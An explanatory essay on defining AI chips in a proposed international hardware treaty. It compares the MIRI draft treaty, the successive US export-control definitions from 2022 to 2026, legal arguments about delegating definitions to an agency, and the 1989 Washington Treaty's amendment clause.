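# Who defines the chips: leaving the technical definitions of AI hardware in a treaty to an international agency

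## What a treaty on AI hardware has to define

A treaty on AI hardware is a proposed international agreement under which states would limit or monitor artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the chips and computers it runs on. No such treaty exists, but several groups of researchers have drafted or outlined one. All of them face the problem of defining the covered hardware, which is the chips, computers and groups of computers to which the treaty's duties apply. A state that joins the treaty (a Party) might have to declare its covered hardware, let inspectors see it and stop selling it to outsiders. Its officials can't do any of this until they can tell a covered chip from any other chip.

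Chips change faster than treaties do. Negotiators could write the definition of AI hardware into the treaty and accept that it will become outdated, or they could set up an international agency to write and revise the definition without a new treaty each time. Giving an international body this kind of power is called delegation. Its drawback is that governments would be agreeing in advance to a definition they have not yet seen.

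### Chips, clusters and training runs

Developers build an AI model by training it. A computer repeatedly runs data through the model, checks the output and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters). The whole process, from start to finish, is called a training run. It consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition, but so much of it that a home computer would take far longer than a human lifetime to finish.

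The central processor of an ordinary computer handles varied tasks, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw images in video games, does thousands of small calculations at once, which is what AI training requires. Manufacturers now sell GPUs and other processors specifically for AI. These data-centre chips are installed in large buildings full of computers. They have more and faster memory than a gaming GPU, and fast connections between them let thousands of them share one training run. A group of chips that work together in this way is called a cluster.

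In everyday use, an AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. That definition is too broad for a treaty, because consumer devices such as gaming cards, laptops and consoles contain the same kind of circuitry.

### Why the proposals aim at hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that such agreements rely largely on controlling hardware. Seven of the eight include a register of where chips are, which requires first deciding which chips belong in it.

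Hardware is a stand-in for what an AI system can do, which is harder to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new system will be able to do, so they limit the amount of computation instead.

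Computation needs chips, which are physical objects that someone has to buy and keep somewhere, unlike software, which anyone can copy in minutes. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because work on the most capable models takes thousands of them. They estimate that sixteen H100s, data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a thousand would have cost more than $30 million.

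Few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors counting new chips would therefore have few places to visit.

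Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of buildings covers 15 per cent of the stock, but Epoch looked only for large sites. The total also depends on which products someone decides to count as frontier AI chips.

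The right threshold for a hardware definition could also change even if nobody released a new chip, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cluster one-third the size would deserve the same scrutiny a year later, and home computers would eventually become a concern too. They propose restricting algorithm research as well as hardware.

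Not all the tools for monitoring chips are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardware-level control is feasible in principle, but that some mechanisms are much further along than others.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. Despite their similar names, FLOP measures the size of a training run by its total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

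Scher and colleagues propose to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and to monitor those above 10^22. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. At full speed, a single H100 would need about 117 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 32 years to reach 10^24. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At the 50 per cent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, each of these times doubles. A drafter can use this arithmetic to turn a limit on training into a limit on hardware, by keeping the computing speed available outside monitored facilities too low to finish a prohibited run in a useful time.

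For the speed of a chip the MIRI authors borrow a measure from US export controls, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *A Guide to AI TOPS and NPU Performance Metrics* counts this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that gives the 989 trillion operations per second mentioned earlier, and multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,824.

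The formula includes bit length because chips usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a manufacturer's choice of number format would otherwise change the score. A chip that performed 1,978 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would also score 15,824. The formula ignores "sparse" speeds, the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for cases where a chip can skip multiplications by zero.

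Under the US export regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, an applicant for a licence to export AI hardware adds up the TPP of every integrated circuit in the item. A server with eight H100s would have a total TPP of 126,592.

Few people have a feel for such numbers, so Scher and colleagues count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. In their draft, the duty to declare and monitor hardware begins at a covered chip cluster, which is a set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. The unit has already changed slightly, since an earlier version of the draft equated one H100 with 990 trillion operations and a TPP of 15,840. A difference of a tenth of a per cent doesn't matter in a discussion paper, but a chip designer working just below a legal limit would want to know which figure applied.

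### Treaty text, annex and agency decision

A definition can sit in three places, and they differ in who can change it and how fast.

The main text of a treaty is what governments negotiate, sign and ratify, often with the approval of their parliaments. Changing it usually means repeating much of that process. An annex is a part of the treaty that holds technical detail such as lists, formulas and numbers. It also binds the Parties, but many treaties make it easier to change than the main text. An agency decision is made by the body that the treaty sets up, within the limits set by the main text and annexes, and doesn't need a parliamentary vote. The technical body is the expert agency that maintains definitions and checks compliance.

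For example, a treaty might oblige each Party to declare its clusters of AI chips, and an annex might define an AI chip as a processor above a certain TPP. When a company released a new processor, the agency would calculate its TPP and, if it was above the threshold, add the processor to a public list. Each step seems to require less judgment than the one before. But if the annex gave no figure and left the agency to decide which processors are "suited to AI", the agency's decisions about the list would largely determine which chips the treaty covers.

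Scher and colleagues defend leaving detail out of the main text by pointing to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which left each country to settle the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That is a fair precedent for how inspections are conducted. But a definition of AI chips also determines which objects the inspectors may ask to see, and governments may well want more control over that.

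### The MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exists in two versions. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It and accompanies a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would lead to human extinction if built with anything like present methods. The later version is a November 2025 report by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's technical governance team. Both versions aim to stop the development of superintelligence until people can pursue it safely, which could take decades according to the report.

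The details are tentative. The web version opens with an admission that its authors are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and both versions describe the numbers as guesses.

The definition of an AI chip is among the treaty's least finished parts. Article II covers specialised integrated circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", with GPUs among the examples, and may also cover hardware designed for another purpose that can be effectively repurposed. According to a bracketed note, the term would "need to be defined more precisely in an Annex", which was left for later. The current wording leaves it unclear whether a high-end gaming card counts. The card is a GPU and its owner can run AI models on it, but its manufacturer designed it mainly for games.

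A reader objected online to the draft's comparison of AI chips with home computers. Scher replied that he and his co-authors largely try to "punt" the question of what counts as an AI chip to the technical body that would help implement the treaty, and that his own opinions on the answer were weak.

The proposal accepts that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, and its central duty doesn't need one. A cluster must be declared and monitored if its total capacity is large enough, provided that its chips could train or run AI models at all. But other duties in the draft apply to AI chips as such. Under Article V, a Party must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. It also may not destroy AI chips without oversight. Read literally, Article V would require the technical body to approve the sale of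 a single gaming card if the annex classed gaming cards as AI chips. This is plainly not the intent, since the cluster threshold was chosen partly to keep ordinary people from breaking the rules by accident, so whoever writes the annex would have to prevent it.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They expect the United States and China to lead any coalition, so its prospects depend most on relations between the two.

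The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in China, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application to the two countries (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*).

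Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described another understanding from the same meeting, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks contains it, as VOA notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Giving an agency the power to define chips for the whole world would be hard to reconcile with that position, though he had also dismissed guardrails two months before he promised some.

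China has meanwhile helped to found an international AI body. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the organization aims for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no duties concerning chips.

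In the most recent step, on 3 December, White House officials met corporate signatories of a voluntary American accord on AI and set dates for external auditors and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those commitments cover the conduct of AI models and the firms that build them, not hardware.

No AI hardware agency exists to observe, so any claim about how one would behave is an inference from drafts like MIRI's and from the record of agencies that maintain definitions in other fields, such as chemicals and nuclear material. There is more direct evidence about the definition of AI chips, because the United States already maintains one for its export controls. The Commerce Department moved on 16 November to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese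 customers rent computing power, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

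## How quickly definitions of AI chips have gone out of date

The United States wrote a legal definition of AI chips into its export controls in October 2022 and has revised the rules built on it many times since. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell a covered chip to China and some other destinations. The drafters of a treaty would have a different purpose but much the same task. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that inspectors would have to label some chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls already do.

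### October 2022: speed and bandwidth

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first definition of AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that took effect for chips on 21 October. It covered any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with chips other than its working memory at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Connection speed matters because a fast chip with slow connections is less useful in a large cluster.

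Both thresholds fitted the A100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 GB/s. But the definition covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either figure. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had connections of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it slowed the connections of the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which was outside the definition even though its score was more than three times the threshold.

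The wording of the rules also caused trouble, and even a numerical definition depended on officials' judgment about what a machine was for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 public comments on its October 2022 rules and answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter pointed out that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked whether the term included any kind of data processing, in which case an internet router might qualify. BIS replied that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment, and that computers built for a single job, such as sequencing DNA, generally fell outside the part of the rule on computers.

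### October 2023: density replaces bandwidth

BIS released a new definition on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. The first had lasted just under thirteen months.

The new definition used the name TPP and specified which operations to count. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its connections. That added the A800 and the H800. It also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 would be covered if its silicon measured about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sold them together.

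Below these limits, BIS created a band of weaker chips that sellers had to notify the government about before exporting. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this band a "gray zone". It began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as explaining that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training.

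The October package contained drafting errors. In reply to one comment, BIS said it was keeping the bandwidth condition, but the new thresholds don't contain one. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) reports that BIS issued another rule in March 2024 to correct and clarify the package.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds for the notification band. Nvidia got it there by cutting the arithmetic speed to about 15 per cent of the H100's, but the H20 can read its memory faster than the H100, at about 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal when someone runs a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each piece of output. TPP doesn't take memory into account, so the score made the H20 look much weaker than it was for this kind of work.

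### 2025: a letter about the H20, and a rule that never applied

By the end of 2024 BIS had begun to control fast memory sold separately from processors (Holland & Knight, 2024). The H20 remained exempt until April 2025, when the government, without changing the published thresholds, told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July, with the thresholds still unchanged, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

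A much larger change, the AI Diffusion Rule, failed in the same months. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies could buy without limit, countries under arms embargo could expect refusal, and each of the rest would have a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, under a lighter procedure.

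Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

### January 2026: the same chips, under a softer policy

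The next revision changed the chance of getting a licence, but not which chips needed one. BIS had presumed it would refuse applications to export advanced chips to China. From 15 January 2026 it would consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (Federal Register, 2026). The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which a chip becomes subject to control.

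BIS fitted the limits in this rule to the products. The rule names two that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces the rule to December 2025, when the administration announced on social media that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, a decision the rule then codified.

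BIS had also learned from earlier redesigns, and it set terms that Nvidia could not have met with a special model for China like the H20. To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what the manufacturer had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples of each shipment, whereas in 2022 BIS had relied on the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

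### November 2026: renting instead of buying

All these rules applied to the sale and movement of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips in this period, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

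BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives certain customers remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. These customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the owner starts renting them to such customers. The same rule finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

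Designing a slower chip doesn't avoid this threshold, since slower chips still count towards the total. A company could instead split its computing power among several sites, but BIS anticipated this and adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work. Operators can still try to keep the share they rent to Chinese customers below the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate that capacity from the rest.

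| In effect from | What BIS measured | What stayed below the line | How long it lasted | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance score of 4,800 and connections of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | Just under 13 months | First version |
| November 2023 | TPP, or a lower TPP with high performance density | H20 | Nearly 17 months until the H20 letter; the thresholds remained | Redesigned chips |
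| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Total TPP per country and per customer | Nothing, since it never applied | Abandoned after 4 months, rescinded after 22 | Policy |
| April 2025 (H20 letter) | The H20, and chips with its memory bandwidth or connection speed | No known product | About 3 months until the government promised licences | Redesigned chip; then policy |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, for easier licensing | H200 and MI325X, both existing products | No end date | Policy |
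| November 2026 | 12 million TPP of remote access | Rented capacity kept under the total | No end date | New use |

### How much of this was technology

It would be easy to read the table as proof that chips outrun any text. About half of it supports that reading.

Redesign is the clearest case. BIS rewrote the definition in 2023 because manufacturers could sell useful chips just below the old one, and it wrote to Nvidia in 2025 for the same reason. Remote access is a weaker case. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the November rule to rapid advances in cloud computing. But companies had rented out computing power long before 2022, and the practice grew in Southeast Asia largely because Chinese firms could no longer buy the chips, so the controls had helped to create this new use.

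The remaining changes were political. One administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule and the next abandoned it. The promise of licences for the H20 and the January 2026 policy also came from decisions about trade with China. Technical experts with the power to update a definition could not have prevented these changes, and might not have wanted to make them.

None of the revisions happened only because chips got faster. A threshold that sets a minimum automatically covers every faster chip, including those that nobody has designed yet. But ordinary products eventually reach it too, and the 2023 definition already covered some gaming cards. The January 2026 upper limit, by contrast, will cover a shrinking share of the market as manufacturers replace the H200 and MI325X, so the policy will tighten whether or not anyone wants it to.

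Thresholds for training runs can also go out of date. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but contains no formula for doing so.

Chipmakers may also redesign their chips less under a treaty than they have under export controls. Nvidia could keep a large market by selling chips that fell just below the controls' limits. The MIRI draft's cluster threshold counts total capacity, so a customer who bought slower chips would reach it with more of them. The incentive to redesign would be stronger for duties that apply to individual AI chips, such as the draft's rule on notice of transfers.

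### What stayed the same

BIS has used TPP in every version of its rules published since 2023, to classify a single chip, set a country's allocation, fix the ceiling for easier licences and limit remote access. The idea is a year older than the name. The figure of 4,800 stayed the same from the first definition to the second, and later rules don't appear to have changed it.

The conditions attached to TPP were much less stable. BIS paired TPP with connection speed in 2022, then with density, then with memory bandwidth. Each covered something that a limit on arithmetic speed alone would have missed, and BIS added two of them after a manufacturer had found a way around the previous version of the rules.

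This suggests that a treaty should fix the measure and let an agency set the numbers. But the agency would also need the power to add a second measure, which is a larger grant of authority than the power to adjust a figure. With power over the numbers alone, it would have had to lower the TPP threshold below 2,368 to cover the H20, and that would also have covered many chips with much slower memory.

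The record also covers only four years, during which the same basic chip design dominated. The 2022 definition already had a special rule for analogue processors, which represent numbers as signal levels instead of strings of bits. BIS treated each of their operations as if it were eight bits long. If unconventional processors like these became important in AI, TPP would depend on more such assumptions, and governments might regret having fixed TPP in the main text.

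### The speed of one agency

BIS filed its November 2026 rule for public inspection on the 16th, and it was in force on the 19th. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. Amending a treaty normally takes far longer than the three days this rule took.

When companies complained that the 2022 rules had arrived without enough warning, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. A treaty agency would have the same problem if it announced months in advance that it would control a particular chip.

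Changing the rules this quickly makes them less predictable for companies. One commenter on the 2022 rules warned that firms without specialist staff would either break them unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. The November 2026 rule immediately affected some designers of advanced chips, including Israeli ones, which faced disruption unless BIS had already approved them, according to Holland & Knight. Data centres that already served Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

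BIS has also told companies that its existing rules covered more than they had thought. Since 2023 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In November 2026 BIS asserted that this requirement had always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it advised firms that had broken the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently assuming it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS issued its rule in November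 under its existing powers.

BIS answers to a single government, which can withdraw its rules, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A state that disagreed with an international agency's interpretation of a definition would have no comparable remedy unless the treaty provided one.

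## Dividing the definition between treaty text, annex and agency

A definition of AI hardware involves several decisions: what the hardware is for, what to measure, how high a score brings a chip under the treaty, how to test the chip, and which products qualify. For each decision, drafters can choose whether governments make it themselves or delegate it to a technical body.

Researchers who study verification have mostly left the question to negotiators. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement enforced through a threshold on computing power must specify which types of chip to track. They analyse only data-centre accelerators and leave others to determine whether someone could break an agreement with consumer GPUs or ordinary processors.

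### When a technical change amounts to a new treaty

International lawyers distinguish two powers that a treaty can give an agency. Legislative power lets it create or amend treaties or issue binding directives. Regulatory power lets it write the administrative rules that implement a treaty, interpret it or fill its gaps. Bradley and Kelley (2008), who draw this distinction in *The Concept of International Delegation*, count changes to annexes as regulation and expect them to reduce states' autonomy less than legislation does. They admit that the boundary is uncertain, because regulation can move so far from the original treaty that it effectively becomes legislation.

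An agency could change who an AI hardware treaty covers by changing a single number in an annex. If the annex set the threshold for a covered cluster at 16 H100-equivalents, as in the MIRI draft, and the agency later lowered it to one, duties written for data centres would also apply to university laboratories, small companies and a few hobbyists. A parliament that had ratified the treaty could fairly complain that it had not approved such broad coverage.

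### The case for delegation

The obvious argument for keeping the definition out of the main treaty text is speed. The first American definition of AI chips lasted thirteen months, and governments could easily take longer than that to negotiate and ratify one amendment to a treaty. Of 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015, 335 contain a built-in amendment procedure, and Parties have amended those 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The comparison probably exaggerates the procedure's effect, since negotiators are more likely to include one when they expect to need it. Most of the procedures also let any Party block a change, so they don't guarantee speed.

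Expertise is another argument for delegation. Bradley and Kelley list gains from specialisation among its main benefits, and few foreign ministries employ people who can check a chipmaker's performance figures. Engineers at an agency would probably have noticed early that the H20's score made it look weaker than it was, though they would have had no special expertise on whether China should be allowed to buy it. But so few companies design advanced AI chips that an agency would have to recruit from the firms it regulates or rely on their data. *The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle, 2008) includes capture by interest groups among the risks of moving decisions to an international body.

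Delegation also leaves less to negotiate before signature, which helps while much of the technology is unfinished. The treaty proposals surveyed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* depend on tools such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, none of which is reliable enough yet. Negotiators can't write the test procedure for a meter that nobody has finished designing. They can, however, decide whether the treaty should cover gaming cards. If they postpone that decision because they disagree, their delegates will have the same disagreement inside the agency. Some governments might also refuse to sign a treaty whose scope they can't predict.

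States can still have much to negotiate after delegating technical definitions to an agency, as research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) shows. These proposed security devices would sit alongside AI chips and enforce agreed rules about their use. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a framework built on them could deal with new problems without a new treaty for each. But someone would have to decide which chips need the device and how large a cluster may operate without it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that countries would have to renegotiate those thresholds continuously, because no technical mechanism could stop a state with its own chip factories from making chips without the device. An agency can make these negotiations more regular and less formal, but it can't make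 a chip-producing state accept a threshold it dislikes.

The last argument is that when a manufacturer designs a chip to fall just below a limit, an agency with power over the definition can respond before many customers have bought it. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives the head of the technical body an emergency power over training thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. Oddly, that power doesn't cover the definition of an AI chip, which is the part of the treaty most vulnerable to evasion through redesign.

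### The case for fixing the definition

Governments that object to delegation usually argue that a state should carry only the obligations it has accepted. Bradley and Kelley argue that a state loses much autonomy when it delegates security matters, but little when it delegates technical coordination among states that want much the same thing. A definition of AI chips involves both. Governments could probably agree on how to count operations per second, but the threshold determines whose computers foreign inspectors may visit.

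Some states also have more to lose than others. In Bradley and Kelley's example, the Dominican Republic formally gives up as much as Iran does by accepting nuclear inspections, but it had no prospect of building nuclear weapons. Similarly, a country without large data centres would lose little if an agency tightened the definition of AI hardware, while the United States and China would lose a great deal. Environmental treaties suggest how powerful states respond to this imbalance. Treaties among states of very unequal economic size are less likely to contain amendment procedures, and the procedures they do contain protect each state's control more strongly.

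Delegating the definition to an agency also raises a difficulty in American law. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), published in the Harvard Law Review, compares the growth of international institutions with the rise of the federal administrative state, and observes that giving these institutions federal powers raises equally important constitutional questions. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, as enforceable American law. A company in the United States might therefore have no duty to follow an agency's new chip threshold until Congress or an American regulator adopted it.

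Consent is the most serious argument against delegation, but it doesn't count against every kind, because states also consent when they ratify a treaty that gives an agency a limited power. The objection grows stronger as the power gets broader and its results get harder to escape. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares flexibility clauses to insurance policies, because they let a government readjust or leave if a treaty turns out worse than it expected. An agency's power to widen a definition is closer to the risk that a government would want to insure against.

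Legal certainty is a weaker reason to fix the definition in the treaty's main text. The owner of a cluster wants to know whether to declare it, and whether the answer will still hold in three years. Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. That is a reason for precision, and a number in an annex is as precise as the same number in the main text. Owners suffer mainly from sudden changes and from new interpretations of existing words. A notice period deals with sudden changes, though it also gives buyers time to stockpile. New interpretations are a danger under a fixed text too, as companies found when the Commerce Department reinterpreted its 2023 rule to cover remote users.

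The remaining fear is that an agency would use its power over the definition to expand its own authority. Guzman and Landsidle consider such fears greatly exaggerated. They could think of no international organization that had amended its constitution to seize power. They also cite a sample of nearly a hundred agreements compiled by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. None of them allowed an outside body to make rules beyond those in the agreement, and only seven allowed the member states to do so. They add that members could leave an organization that overreached.

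This is good evidence about open seizures of power, but weaker evidence about AI hardware, partly because the organizations in the sample had so little power to abuse. An agency can also expand its power by interpretation, without amending anything. Guzman and Landsidle themselves describe how the United Nations Human Rights Committee claimed in 1994 that it could strike out a state's reservation to a treaty and hold the state to the whole text. They dismiss the claim as legally baseless, and they may be right, but the committee still made it. Bradley and Kelley describe a case with larger consequences, which began when the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about consular relations in the 1960s. From the late 1990s the court applied one provision of the consular treaty to American death-penalty cases, and the United States eventually withdrew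 from the jurisdictional agreement.

The option to leave a treaty on AI hardware would protect some states much more than others. The United States and China could each use the threat of leaving to restrain the agency, because the treaty would lose most of its value if either left. A smaller state could not do the same, because it would lose its supply of chips if it left over a disputed definition. Article I of the MIRI draft denies non-Parties access to AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence.

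### The Washington Treaty: a chip definition open to amendment

Governments have already negotiated one treaty that had to define a chip. The Washington Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits, adopted in May 1989, was meant to prevent the copying of layout designs, the three-dimensional arrangements of a chip's components and connections. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) prepared the draft and proposed that the treaty's Assembly, in which each Party has a vote, could amend the definitions of a microchip and of a layout design. Chip technology was "in rapid evolution", and the drafters wanted governments to be able to update the definitions without a full revision conference.

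Amending the definitions was harder than changing administrative provisions. It required four-fifths of the votes cast, whereas three-fourths was enough to change the tasks of WIPO's staff. The European Community thought three-fourths was sufficient for everything. It accepted that a change might bind it against its will, provided that the procedure covered only the technical definitions, the staff's tasks and the settlement of disputes. It also expected its votes and allies in the Assembly to keep that risk small, which a country without allies could not have expected.

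The final version of Article 11, in the text that WIPO publishes, requires four-fifths of the votes cast for every amendment under the procedure. A proposal has to reach the Parties at least six months before the Assembly considers it. The amendment takes effect three months after three-fourths of the Parties have accepted it under their own constitutional processes, and it then binds all of them except those that have given notice of leaving. Unlike the draft, the final text also bars anyone from proposing an amendment during the treaty's first five years in force.

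Together, these periods would have delayed any change to the definition of a chip until at least five years and nine months after the treaty entered into force, plus however long the national acceptances took. The Commerce Department has been defining AI chips for less time than that. The power went to governments acting jointly rather than to experts, so most of the work of getting governments to consent still had to be done for each change.

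Nobody has used the procedure, because the treaty never entered into force. It needed five ratifications or accessions, but WIPO's *Washington Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* lists only three, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt and Saint Lucia. China and India are among the eight signatories listed in WIPO's *Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* (2020), but neither ratified it. The United States and Japan, the leading chip producers of the time, voted against the treaty mainly because they considered its protection too weak, so the amendment clause doesn't appear to have been the obstacle.

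The Washington Treaty's definitions survived through the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, which obliges members to protect chip layouts according to most of the treaty's substantive articles. In *Washington Treaty* (2016), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, UK government officials cited this obligation and said Britain had no plans to join the older treaty. TRIPS took over the article containing the definitions but left out Article 11, so the 1989 definition of a chip is part of world trade law today without the procedure its drafters thought it would need.

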